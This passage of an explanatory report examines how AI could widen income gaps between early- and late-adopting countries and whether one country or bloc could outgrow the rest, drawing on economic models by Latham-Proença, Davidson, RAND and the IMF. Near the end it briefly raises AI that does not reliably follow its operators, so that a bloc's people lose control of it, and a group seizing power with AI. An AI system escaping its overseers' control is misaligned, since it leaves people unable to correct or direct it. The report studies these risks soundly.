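where *B* is the final rise in the growth rate. The version that adopts at once ends up with the equivalent of *D* extra years of fully boosted growth. With *B* at 0.16 and *D* at 10, its income is 4.95 times as high. The gap keeps widening for 25 years and then stays at that level.

Even with the delay, people in developing countries other than China become much richer in this scenario. Their average income starts at $4,200. Under Latham-Proença's settings, it would reach about $22,000 after 25 years with the delay and about $108,000 without it.

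The gap is smaller if machines take over only some of the tasks that people do now:

| Share of today's human tasks automated | Final growth at the frontier | Rise in growth (*B*) | Gap after a 5-year lag | Gap after a 10-year lag | Gap after a 13-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 16 points | 2.2-fold | 5.0-fold | 8.0-fold |
| 75% | 12.1% | about 10 points | 1.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
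| 50% | 7.7% | about 6 points | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.1-fold |

The last column extends the model beyond Latham-Proença's own results to show what an export restriction might do. Suppose a restriction permanently doubles the cost of machines in a country because its firms must buy through middlemen or use weaker chips. *R* doubles, so machine costs have to halve one more time, and the lag grows from ten years to 13. With full automation, the gap widens by a factor of $e^{0.16 \times 3}$, or about 1.6. With 50% automation, the factor is about 1.2.

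In this model, a foreign restriction that doubles machine costs does the same damage as the rise in interest rates from 5% to 20% in the earlier example. A government worried about being cut off could therefore gain just as much by fixing its own banks or power grid. A refusal to sell at any price would be different, because waiting for costs to fall wouldn't help.

### Where the 18% comes from

The fivefold gap depends heavily on growth reaching 18% a year. Latham-Proença took this number from a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who modelled an economy where machines can do all the work. They assumed that each year, a dollar of machinery produces 50 cents of output and a tenth of the machinery wears out. In their model, people choose to invest 56% of output, so the stock of machines grows by 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 18% a year.

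Nobody knows what these numbers would be in a real automated economy. A ten-year lag would produce a 2.2-fold gap if growth reached only 10%, and a 16-fold gap if it reached 30%. Coefficient Giving also assumes that robots will be able to do most physical work. It concedes that its argument matters much less if they can't, because poor countries could then specialise in physical work and sell the results to richer ones.

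Most forecasters expect far less growth. Coefficient Giving cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which AI experts predicted growth of roughly 5% a year in 2050, even if AI progresses rapidly. At that rate, which is three percentage points above today's, income would be 35% higher without a ten-year lag than with one. Many economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to annual growth. If it adds half a point, the same lag would lower income by about 5%. A poor country would still want to avoid that loss, but it is far smaller than the gap between $22,000 and $108,000.

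### How earlier technologies spread

The ten-year lag has better evidence behind it than the 18%. It draws on Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, who studied how 25 technologies spread through 139 countries over two centuries. They measured how many years passed between a technology's invention and its arrival in each country. The average was 42 years, but recent technologies spread much faster:

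| Technology | Average wait | Fast adopters | Slow adopters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 6 years | 3 years | 9 years | 6 years |
| Personal computers | 14 years | 11 years | 17 years | 6 years |
| Mobile phones | 14 years | 11 years | 19 years | 8 years |

Here, fast adopters are countries at the 10th percentile of waiting time for new inventions, and slow adopters are those at the 90th. The gap between their waits matters more than the average wait in measuring the lag behind the frontier, because rich countries also have to wait for new inventions.

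A technology can arrive in a country long before most firms use it, so Comin and Mestieri also measured how intensively each country used a technology after it arrived. Non-Western countries averaged only 47% of the Western level. Over the two centuries, poor countries caught up in how soon they got new technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them. Slow arrival accounts for a significant part of the nineteenth-century divergence in incomes, and low use accounts for the divergence in the twentieth. An earlier version of their paper attributed 80% of the divergence between rich and poor countries since 1820 to these two patterns together.

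Latham-Proença adds a few years to the six-to-eight-year difference in arrival to allow for low use, which gives the ten-year lag. But low use may be permanent, which a longer delay can't represent. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of Coefficient Giving's essay, pointed out that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies. Electricity, for example, still hasn't reached everyone. If a poor country stopped at 75% automation while the frontier reached 100%, its growth would settle about six percentage points below what it could have been. The gap would then double every 12 years instead of levelling off.

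More recent research is more encouraging. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the data to 31 technologies, including newer digital ones. It found that the average adoption lag had fallen from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones. Developing economies still used technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced economies did, but the gap had begun to close for post-2000 technologies. *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?*, from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, attributes this partly to falling hardware costs and designs that suit mobile phones.

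Different uses of AI will probably spread in different ways. A chatbot on a phone needs little new equipment, so it could spread as smartphones did, though even smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. An automated factory also needs steady power, expensive machines and people who can repair them.

### Whether the gap would close again

Nothing in Latham-Proença's model would close the gap after 25 years, but something in real economies might. If the boost from AI were temporary, the poor country would still be growing fast when the frontier slowed, and would catch up. Poor countries might also copy new ideas for free and grow faster than the leaders. Coefficient Giving thinks it would be unwise to count on this, because machines have owners and prices in a way that ideas don't. If growth at the frontier kept accelerating, the gap would keep widening.

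Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, reports that many poorer countries have grown faster than rich ones since the early 1990s. But Imam also estimates that about a third of the narrowing in the gap from 1960 to 2019 came from countries near the top falling back, as Japan did after its boom. An AI boom in the rich countries would end that source of narrowing. The other two thirds is good evidence that poorer countries can catch up. Much of it happened in East and Southeast Asia, though, where countries grew by exporting manufactured goods, and AI may make that route harder to follow.

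### Losing foreign customers

South Korea had almost no natural resources and a GDP of $67 per person in 1953. It began by making cheap goods such as textiles, and used what it earned and learned to move into heavy industry and then electronics. By 2020, its GDP per person was $33,000, according to *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (Cheng, 2025). When a poor country starts to industrialize, low wages are its main advantage. An American garment worker who earns $150 a day costs 50 times as much as a worker in a poor country who earns $3, so the poor country can win the order even if shipping is expensive and some of the goods are faulty.

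Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show how AI could take this advantage away and leave a country poorer while the world gets richer. Suppose world income is 100 and workers receive 60 of it. New machines raise world income to 110 but cut labour's share to 50%, so workers receive 55. If a country owns no machines and supplies a tenth of the world's labour, its income falls from 6 to 5.5. To break even, it would need world income to rise by 20% instead of 10%.

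Whether this happens depends on how much machinery the world already has. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, automation raises output more when machines are plentiful, and above a certain level the extra output more than makes up for labour's smaller share. The loss may also be temporary, because high profits encourage people to build more machines, which raises wages again if labour is the only scarce input. But if land or natural resources are also scarce, their owners may take the gains, and workers could be permanently worse off.

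A government can tax the winners from automation and compensate the losers if both are in the same country. If American companies win and Kenyan workers lose, no government has authority over both.

Low wages delay automation in a country's own companies but may not protect its export jobs for as long. Suppose a call-centre worker in Kenya costs $3 an hour, while AI that does the same job costs $2 in the United States and $4 in Kenya, where power and borrowing are more expensive. An American company would replace the Kenyan worker with AI, but a Kenyan bank would keep its human staff. Kenya would lose the export income years before its own companies gained much from AI.

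Several governments are counting on this kind of work. Cheng reports that Kenya wants to attract a million outsourcing jobs over five years, such as answering calls and labelling data. India may lose around half a million outsourcing jobs over three years. In Bangladesh, some experts think 60% of garment jobs could disappear within 15 years, partly because factories increasingly need AI-powered cutting machines to compete, and new entrants can't afford them. The figures for India and Bangladesh are forecasts, and Cheng says it is too early for concrete evidence of AI's effect on manufacturing.

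If the forecasts are right, these countries would lose training as well as wages. Workers in export factories learn quality control and precision manufacturing, and later take those skills to other companies or start their own. A factory that employs 50 people instead of 1,000 trains far fewer workers.

Countries that export natural resources face a different risk. Korinek and Stiglitz thought AI would probably reduce the world's total demand for energy and raw materials by making production more efficient. That would badly hurt a country that sells oil to pay for food. Coefficient Giving, writing five years later, expects demand to rise for the materials used to build the new machines and the energy needed to run them. Both could be right about different resources, and Korinek and Stiglitz expect exporters of oil and of rare earths to fare very differently. A copper exporter might do well,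 at least until most of the machines the world wanted had been built.

### Profits and taxes that go abroad

AI can also take income away from people who serve customers in their own country. A village's best cobbler can mend only so many shoes, which leaves some business for the others, but a software company can serve the whole world at little extra cost. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, Korinek and Stiglitz use this comparison to show why a few companies in a few countries may take most of the market.

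Suppose Belmoran companies pay bookkeepers 100 million a year, then replace them with a foreign AI service that costs 40 million. Their profits rise by 60 million. The government taxes wages at 25% and profits at 20%.

| | All the bookkeepers find equally well-paid work | None of them find work |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wages | 0 | −100 million |
| Change in company profits | +60 million | +60 million |
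| Change in Belmoran incomes before tax | +60 million | −40 million |
| Change in tax revenue | +12 million | −13 million |

The same 40 million goes abroad in both cases, so a large payment to a foreign AI company isn't enough to show that Belmora has lost out. That depends mostly on whether the bookkeepers can do other work that is equally valuable. If they can't, the government has less money just when more people need its help.

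If the supplier were Belmoran, the 40 million would stay in the country and the government could tax the profit on it. Taxing a foreign company is harder, especially if it has no office or staff in Belmora. Korinek and Stiglitz want global tax rules that let governments tax transactions within their borders. They also doubt that poor countries could control the digital giants on their own, because even the European Union has found this difficult.

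### What the IMF expects

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects AI to help poorer countries grow, but by less than richer ones. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of the world economy in which growth gains in advanced economies are more than double those in low-income countries. Better preparation and access to technology would help poorer countries but wouldn't eliminate the gap.

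In *Unlocking the Potential*, another IMF paper, Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026) looked at sub-Saharan Africa in more detail. To estimate the gains from AI, they multiplied the share of work that AI can affect by the share of workers or firms likely to use it and by the savings on each task. About 77% of African jobs involve little that current AI can do, compared with about 45% in Europe. This protects workers from losing their jobs to AI, but it limits what their countries can gain.

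Under current conditions, Schindler and colleagues expect AI to raise the region's productivity by only 0.2% in total over the next decade, compared with about 1% in Europe. In IPS's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026), IMF researchers called a gain of that size "little more than a rounding error". In the high-adoption scenario, the gain rises to 2.1%, with faster adoption adding 0.8 percentage points, AI in farming another 0.8, and use in other sectors 0.3. Including extra investment and other effects, GDP would be about 4% higher after ten years.

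The African Development Bank published a far more optimistic estimate, by the consulting firm Bazara Tech, that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035, nearly a third of the continent's current output, according to TechAfrica News (2025). This estimate covers all of Africa, while the IMF's 4% covers only sub-Saharan Africa, but that can't explain most of the gap. Schindler and colleagues' estimate is easier to trust because they show how much each assumption contributes.

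The IMF's estimate of the loss from slow adoption is much smaller than Latham-Proença's fivefold gap, but the IMF estimates what roughly today's AI could do in ten years, while Latham-Proença considers what would happen if machines took over all human work within 15 years. If robots became good at farming and construction, some of the 77% of African jobs that AI now barely affects could be among the most affected.

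### Who uses AI so far

People in richer countries use AI much more than people in poorer ones. Think Digital's *Global AI adoption in 2025* cites Microsoft's estimate that 24.7% of working-age people in the global North had used a generative AI product in late 2025, compared with 14.1% in the global South. Adoption had grown nearly twice as fast in the North. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reported that the gap had widened further by May 2026, although some Asian countries were catching up as models improved in non-European languages. Microsoft's estimates rely mainly on computers running its own software, so they may be less accurate in countries where most people go online by phone.

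These figures count a student who asked one question the same as a company that automated its accounts. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, examined what people used AI for in samples of a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They estimated that AI was saving time worth $2.7 trillion a year in 86 countries, or 3.4% of those countries' GDP. That figure is the cost of the time saved, not extra output, and it could range from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion depending on how much of the market Claude represents.

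Fan and Nguyen also measured how much of the gains go to a country's better-paid occupations. On their index, 0 means no group gains more than its share of jobs, and values near 1 mean nearly all the gains go to the better-paid occupations. The United States scored 0.49, while Tanzania, where professionals make up fewer than 5% of workers, scored 0.98. A Tanzanian lawyer may use AI as much as an American one, but hardly any of Tanzania's farmers or shop workers use it in their jobs. Comin and Mestieri found the same pattern with older technologies, which reached poor countries but did not spread widely within them.

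This may be changing. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the gains became less concentrated in 53 of 110 countries, up from 32 of 108 in the previous three months. Concentration was more likely to fall where English is an official language, perhaps because the models contain more information about how institutions in those countries work. But the data come from one company's product, Claude, and part of the change may reflect new kinds of customers choosing it.

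### Expertise without the experts

Poor countries may also have more to gain from AI, because they are short of the expertise it can provide. A Nigerian chemical plant that can't find enough engineers might run with fewer of them if AI could answer its operators' questions. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) claims that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, on the large condition that governments act quickly to improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions.

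The Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says these countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026). They do need to adapt it to local languages and institutions. The Bank also thinks they have less to fear from job losses. It estimates that 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation by generative AI, compared with over three times that share in rich countries, according to Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026).

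Most of Africa built few fixed telephone lines and went straight to mobile networks, which were cheaper to set up. Services such as Kenya's M-Pesa then let people without bank accounts send money by phone, and sub-Saharan Africa became the world leader in mobile money. Phones spread quickly partly because people could buy them one at a time, but a country that wants automated factories can't skip the power grid so easily.

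Some of the evidence that AI helps in poor countries comes from randomised experiments, which give a service to people chosen at random and compare them with people who don't get it. Schindler and colleagues cite research on a trial in Nigerian secondary schools, where students tutored with a chatbot for six weeks gained as much as they normally would in roughly two years of school. They also cite trials in five African countries in which digital advice raised farmers' yields by up to 15%, or by 20% to 30% when farmers also got other inputs.

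Other results are less certain. In another study that Schindler and colleagues cite, farmers who received AI advice by text message had 16.6% higher yields and 23% higher farm incomes than similar farmers who didn't. But the researchers matched the two groups afterwards instead of assigning farmers at random, so those who received the advice may already have been more ambitious. A Kenyan study of nearly 40,000 patient visits found that clinicians with AI support made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Fewer errors should mean healthier patients, but patients' health has to be measured separately.

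Experiments also can't show how many people will use AI if nobody organises it for them. Imas notes in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that controlled studies tend to find AI narrowing the gap between weaker and stronger workers, while data on ordinary use show that better-off people use it most. In a controlled study, everyone in the AI group gets access, instructions to use it and usually training. Outside a study, a farmer has to hear about the service, own a phone, afford the data and trust the advice.

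Even a large gain in one sector may add little to national income. Suppose farming produces a fifth of a country's output and a third of its farms raise their yields by 15%. National output would rise by about 1%, close to the 0.8 points that Schindler and colleagues expect AI in farming to add to productivity. But a 15% larger harvest matters a great deal to a family that lives on what it grows.

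Latham-Proença's formula also suggests that phone-based advice could reach poor countries much sooner than robots. If *R* were only 2 for a chatbot, because it runs on phones people already own, the lag would be about three years instead of ten. A government could shorten the lag further by paying for translation and mobile data, which costs far less than helping firms buy robots. But even a farmer with excellent advice would still have to plant by hand, while a competitor abroad may have robots to do it.

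## Whether one country or bloc could outgrow all the others

In Latham-Proença's model, the income gap between early and late adopters of AI stops widening once growth settles at a steady rate. If growth kept speeding up, the gap would keep widening, and one country could end up producing nearly everything and become dominant without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay whose conclusions are "lightly held".

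### How a lead could widen

Two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. If the United States produces eight times as much as the United Kingdom and both grow 2% a year, it will still produce eight times as much in a century. Davidson considers what would happen if bigger economies grew faster, using the formula

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *Y*(*t*) is output after *t* years, and *k* sets the speed. An economy's growth rate at any moment is *k* times its output. Suppose *k* is 0.01, and two countries that neither trade nor copy from each other start with outputs of 2 and 1:

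| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.3 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.7 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0% | 51 |

The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it can't describe a real economy for that long. The argument still holds if growth becomes very fast before it reaches a limit.

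As with the adoption lag, a lead of a fixed number of years means a larger gap in output when growth is faster. A country that is 50% larger than another is 14 years ahead of it if both grow 3% a year. Once both have sped up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large. The follower would catch up only if technology eventually reached its limits.

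### Whether growth would keep speeding up

Growth can accelerate only if extra output leads to still more output. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the case that AI could create this feedback loop. For much of history, extra output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke around 1900, as birth rates fell in richer countries. AI that could replace workers would restore it, because an economy could use its output to build more AI workers.

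New ideas get harder to find, which weakens the loop. Suppose that increasing the stock of machines and AI workers by 1% directly raises output by β%. Using an estimate for the US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth accelerates if β + 0.32 is greater than 1, which means β must be above 0.68. The 0.32 comes from the extra research that the economy can fund as it grows. If doubling the number of factories and workers would double output, β is 1, well above the threshold. A shortage of land or energy would lower β.

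Growth could also be very fast without accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware able to do one person's work might cost about $15,000, based on a guess at how much computation a human brain does. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth. But if every country grew at 30% a year, their relative sizes wouldn't change. The leader could outgrow the others only if its growth accelerated or it had AI that they couldn't get.

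Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Many economists, including Acemoglu, expect far less. He has estimated that AI will add only 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points to growth over a decade, and William Nordhaus concluded in 2021 that runaway growth was not imminent. The "weak links" that Aghion and colleagues describe could also hold growth back even if machines did most tasks.

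*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares an economy where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them. In simulations of 2025 to 2045, the economy with autonomous AI grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster. A few extreme simulations pulled up that average, and the median was 2.6 points. If the United States alone grew 2.6 points a year faster than other countries for 20 years, its share of world output would rise from about 25% to 36%. Even after that large increase, it would still produce much less than all other countries combined.

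### Why the leader needs half the world's output

If the United States stopped trading with everyone else, the other countries, which together produce 75% of world output, could still trade among themselves. In Davidson's model, they would act as one larger economy and outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

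Davidson thinks a country that led in AI might outgrow all the others. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output also rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 70% of the total. The same relative growth in China would raise its share from about 20% to two-thirds. But Britain is a weak precedent, because its rise took four centuries, included building an empire, and never brought it close to half of world output.

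The United States could also form a bloc with its allies. On Davidson's rounded figures, the United States has 25% of world output, the European Union 15%, Japan 4%, the United Kingdom 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. These add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia left. Its lead would also widen slowly. The bloc would start 2% larger than the rest of the world and, by the formula above, would become twice as large only after the rest had grown about 25-fold.

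Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs, as the AI supply chain shows. Davidson replies that the leading country might accept the losses from ending trade with the others. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still do so. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawing to get a deal that preserved its lead. If its output was doubling every year, it would soon make up for a temporary loss.

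This reply assumes that both sides suffer equally. Suppose the leader produces 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of its production, while the others lose only one-third of theirs. The leader falls from 60 to 20 and the others from 40 to about 27, so the leader no longer has a majority. Countries that control choke-points would have a good chance of causing this kind of damage.

### Copying the leader

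Followers can also copy what the leader invents, and Davidson finds this the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting technology that already existed. An announcement alone can help a rival. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer a question, and Davidson thinks this made similar systems much easier to build. Competitors can also train a model on another model's answers, or buy a robot and take it apart.

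The leader's own companies would help spread its technology because they would want to sell it. American AI might be able to design an excellent robot, but most of the world's factories and factory workers are outside the United States. A German manufacturer might therefore pay for American AI to help it build robots in Germany. Those robots could then build more robots there, and the German government could tax the profits. The manufacturer might keep most of the gains if several American AI companies competed for the work, but a single American supplier could charge enough to take most of them.

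Copying might still be too slow if the leader advanced very fast. Suppose a follower takes a year to copy each new technology. If output doubles every 30 years, being a year behind makes the follower only about 2% poorer, but if output doubles every three months, the leader is 16 times as rich. Followers with good AI could use it to copy faster, so the result depends on how close their AI is to the leader's. The best Chinese models are about three months behind the best publicly available ones, which would be a small gap at today's growth rates but not if output doubled every month.

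Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It would have to block sales that its companies wanted to make, and accept being poorer for a while. The United States isn't currently coordinated enough to do this, and many Americans would object to cutting off other democracies. A small group that had seized power with AI might do it. A bloc of the United States and its allies might also do it to outgrow authoritarian countries, by extending the present controls on chips. This would be hard, because smuggling and renting have weakened even those controls, and ideas are much harder to guard than chips.

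### Allies, space and a single company

A bloc that outgrew everyone else would also set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the world economy, and 51 of them join together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who saw this coming might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding promises could hold a bloc together. A single country would have less trouble, because its government could stop a group of citizens from breaking away.

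Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would keep a huge advantage even after others copied its technology. It is uncertain whether the leading country could claim more than its share. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if the others saw the danger and competed for them.

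Davidson also thinks it is plausible but unlikely that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and before a rival caught up, it would have to build more factories, robots and other physical capital than everyone else owned. The world has about $400 trillion of such capital, so a company that started with $1 trillion would need to double its capital nine times. If it had nine months, it would have to double its capital every month. Davidson estimates that each doubling would take about a year when AI first became able to do all human work, but could be much faster after a burst of progress in AI. The company's own government would also have strong reasons to step in.

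### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

The RAND model in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) tracks three gaps between a leading bloc and a following one, rather than assuming that bigger economies grow faster. The gaps are in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can't restore the balance soon enough to matter.

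If both blocs have enough hardware, the model comes down to two equations once any initial head start has ended:

$$\text{yearly change in } x = \lambda_x x + \beta z$$

$$\text{yearly change in } z = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

Here *x* is the gap in the quality of AI and *z* is the gap in its use, both on a logarithmic scale. If λₓ is negative, the follower closes the quality gap by copying, and a value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years. If λₓ is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI faster than the follower can copy it. λ_z is the corresponding rate for the gap in use, and is always negative in the model. The gaps are linked by β, which measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and ρ, which measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

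The lead fades only if

$$\lambda_x + \lambda_z < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda_x\lambda_z > \beta\rho$$

The gaps therefore close only if copying is stronger than the links through which each gap widens the other. Suppose λₓ and λ_z are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04, and the leader starts with twice the follower's income and is equally far ahead in quality and use. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and after 20 years the leader is only about 10% richer. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and after 20 years the leader is about 170 times as rich. A fairly small change in β and ρ, which nobody has measured, can therefore change the outcome from near-equality to total dominance.

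A shortage of hardware slows the leader down, but it can also protect the lead. A richer bloc can buy more data centres, run more AI on them, learn from the results and become richer still. If leads in quality and hardware both fade at 20% a year, Sytsma's condition implies that the leader must put over 3% of its output into AI hardware for this loop to work, even if it learns as much from using AI as the model allows. In late 2025, worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was about 0.4% of world output.

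### What the simulations found

Because the true values are unknown, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, choosing values at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. These were the results after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts:

| Head start | Investment response | Lead fades | Lead grows, but not to a hundredfold | Lead reaches a hundredfold |
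|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start hardly changed whether the lead grew, but it made a hundredfold income gap more likely. To open such a gap in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the leader then spent 10% of its output on AI hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's annual output each year. In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years.

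Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λₓ, meaning that AI progress reinforced itself. These runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap. In another 80, the main cause was the leader's reinvestment in hardware. Only two reached it purely because wider use and better AI reinforced each other, since leaders on that path usually ran short of hardware.

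### How much the assumptions decide

Sytsma sampled λₓ evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, which made it positive in about 62.5% of the simulations. With the ranges used for the other parameters, the lead always grows when λₓ is positive. These ranges therefore guaranteed a growing lead in most of the simulations, so the finding that only about 20% converged is weak evidence of what is likely to happen.

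It is more useful to separate the two kinds of simulation. About 2,500 of the 4,000 should have had a positive λₓ, and 1,942 of those reached a hundredfold gap, or about 78%. Of the 1,500 or so with a negative λₓ, only 82 did, or about 5%. Readers can combine these rates with their own view of how likely AI progress is to reinforce itself:

| Chance that λₓ is positive | Share reaching a hundredfold gap |
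|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 62.5%, as in the simulations | 51% |
| 90% | 71% |

Even these figures aren't real probabilities, because they still use all of Sytsma's other ranges. The upper limit of 0.50 for λₓ is particularly uncertain. Sytsma started with an estimate that AI could make software progress four times as fast, then assumed half of that progress would matter for the wider economy and a quarter of the speed-up would survive copying. If only a tenth survived, the limit would be about 0.2, and λₓ would be positive in about 41% of simulations instead of 62.5%.

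Sytsma presents the simulations as a way to find out which forces matter, not as a forecast. A hundredfold gap is common in the simulations if AI progress reinforces itself faster than others can copy it, and rare otherwise.

### Whether the follower could stop it

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The most effective response was "full-stack denial", which combines tight controls on advanced computing with measures to slow the leader's investment in hardware. The other was "ecosystem containment", which tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. These are the results for the strongest version of each:

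| Follower's response | Hundredfold gap averted, AI progress reinforces itself | Hundredfold gap averted, AI progress doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

The difference comes largely from how strongly the follower can act. Strong denial lowers λₓ by 0.06, so if λₓ starts at 0.3, it only falls to 0.24 and the lead keeps growing. Where AI progress doesn't reinforce itself, the lead depends on several weaker links, and weakening all of them together is usually enough to stop it growing. The 93% figure comes from only about 80 simulations.

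Acting sooner helps. If the follower begins strong denial when the gap is much smaller, it prevents the hundredfold outcome in about a quarter of the cases where AI progress reinforces itself. But a small gap is harder to recognise as dangerous, and the follower would suffer at once from any retaliation.

The follower must also control a supply it can withhold from the leader, as China does with refined minerals. With American chip controls, the leader restricts the follower instead. In the model, that would slow copying and so make the lead more likely to grow.

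### Whether AI progress already reinforces itself

Much depends on λₓ, and the best evidence about it is whether better AI is speeding up AI research. AI's share of that research is growing. Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

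But a feedback loop can exist without making progress accelerate. For example, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips help engineers design better chips. For AI's loop to accelerate progress, it has to be strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding each new improvement.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much AI would have to speed up AI research for progress to keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. Each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable models are, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports suggest that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. That is about three-fifths of the required gain, which suggests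 that λₓ is still negative even before anyone copies the leader.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and they think the 9% has been rising. The calculation rests partly on how much faster engineers say AI makes them. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported a gain of roughly four times for Claude Mythos Preview. Lines of code added per Anthropic engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and mid-2026, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

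Several things could stop the loop from getting strong enough. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers might have to wait for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other training that didn't go directly into a released model. Some improvements also run out. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, engineers can at most double its speed by using the rest.

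Large numbers of AI researchers may also be a poor substitute for good ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises a standard model for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates which research tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them. On this view, more efficient AI wouldn't be enough if it still couldn't do the hardest parts of the research.

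Even if AI research accelerated, the leader's economy might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making AI software more efficient, from the broad abilities that most businesses need. Programs can check efficiency automatically, so AI might improve very quickly at that task but slowly at running a hospital. In a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, far below the 26 percentage points a year that a hundredfold gap requires.

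If the bottlenecks disappeared, countries with the most chips would probably benefit most. In the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios, The Decoder reports, AI improves itself and only computing power limits the pace. An American lead in computing would then matter much more than it does now, when Chinese developers can stay close behind with far fewer chips.

### What the models leave out

Both models describe economies that compete peacefully. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. Sytsma's RAND model leaves out alliances and most trade, although the follower might sell the leader something it needs or join with other countries to build a larger bloc. It also assumes that AI can replace people in all work and reliably does what its operators want. If AI didn't reliably do what they want, the leading bloc could outgrow everyone else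 while its own people lost control of it.

The RAND model also makes extreme gaps easier to reach through the simplifying assumption that copying doesn't get proportionally stronger as the gap widens. A country that is far behind usually has more to copy and more reason to try. Sytsma notes that allowing for this would make leads less likely to grow, and that some gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead be very large but limited.

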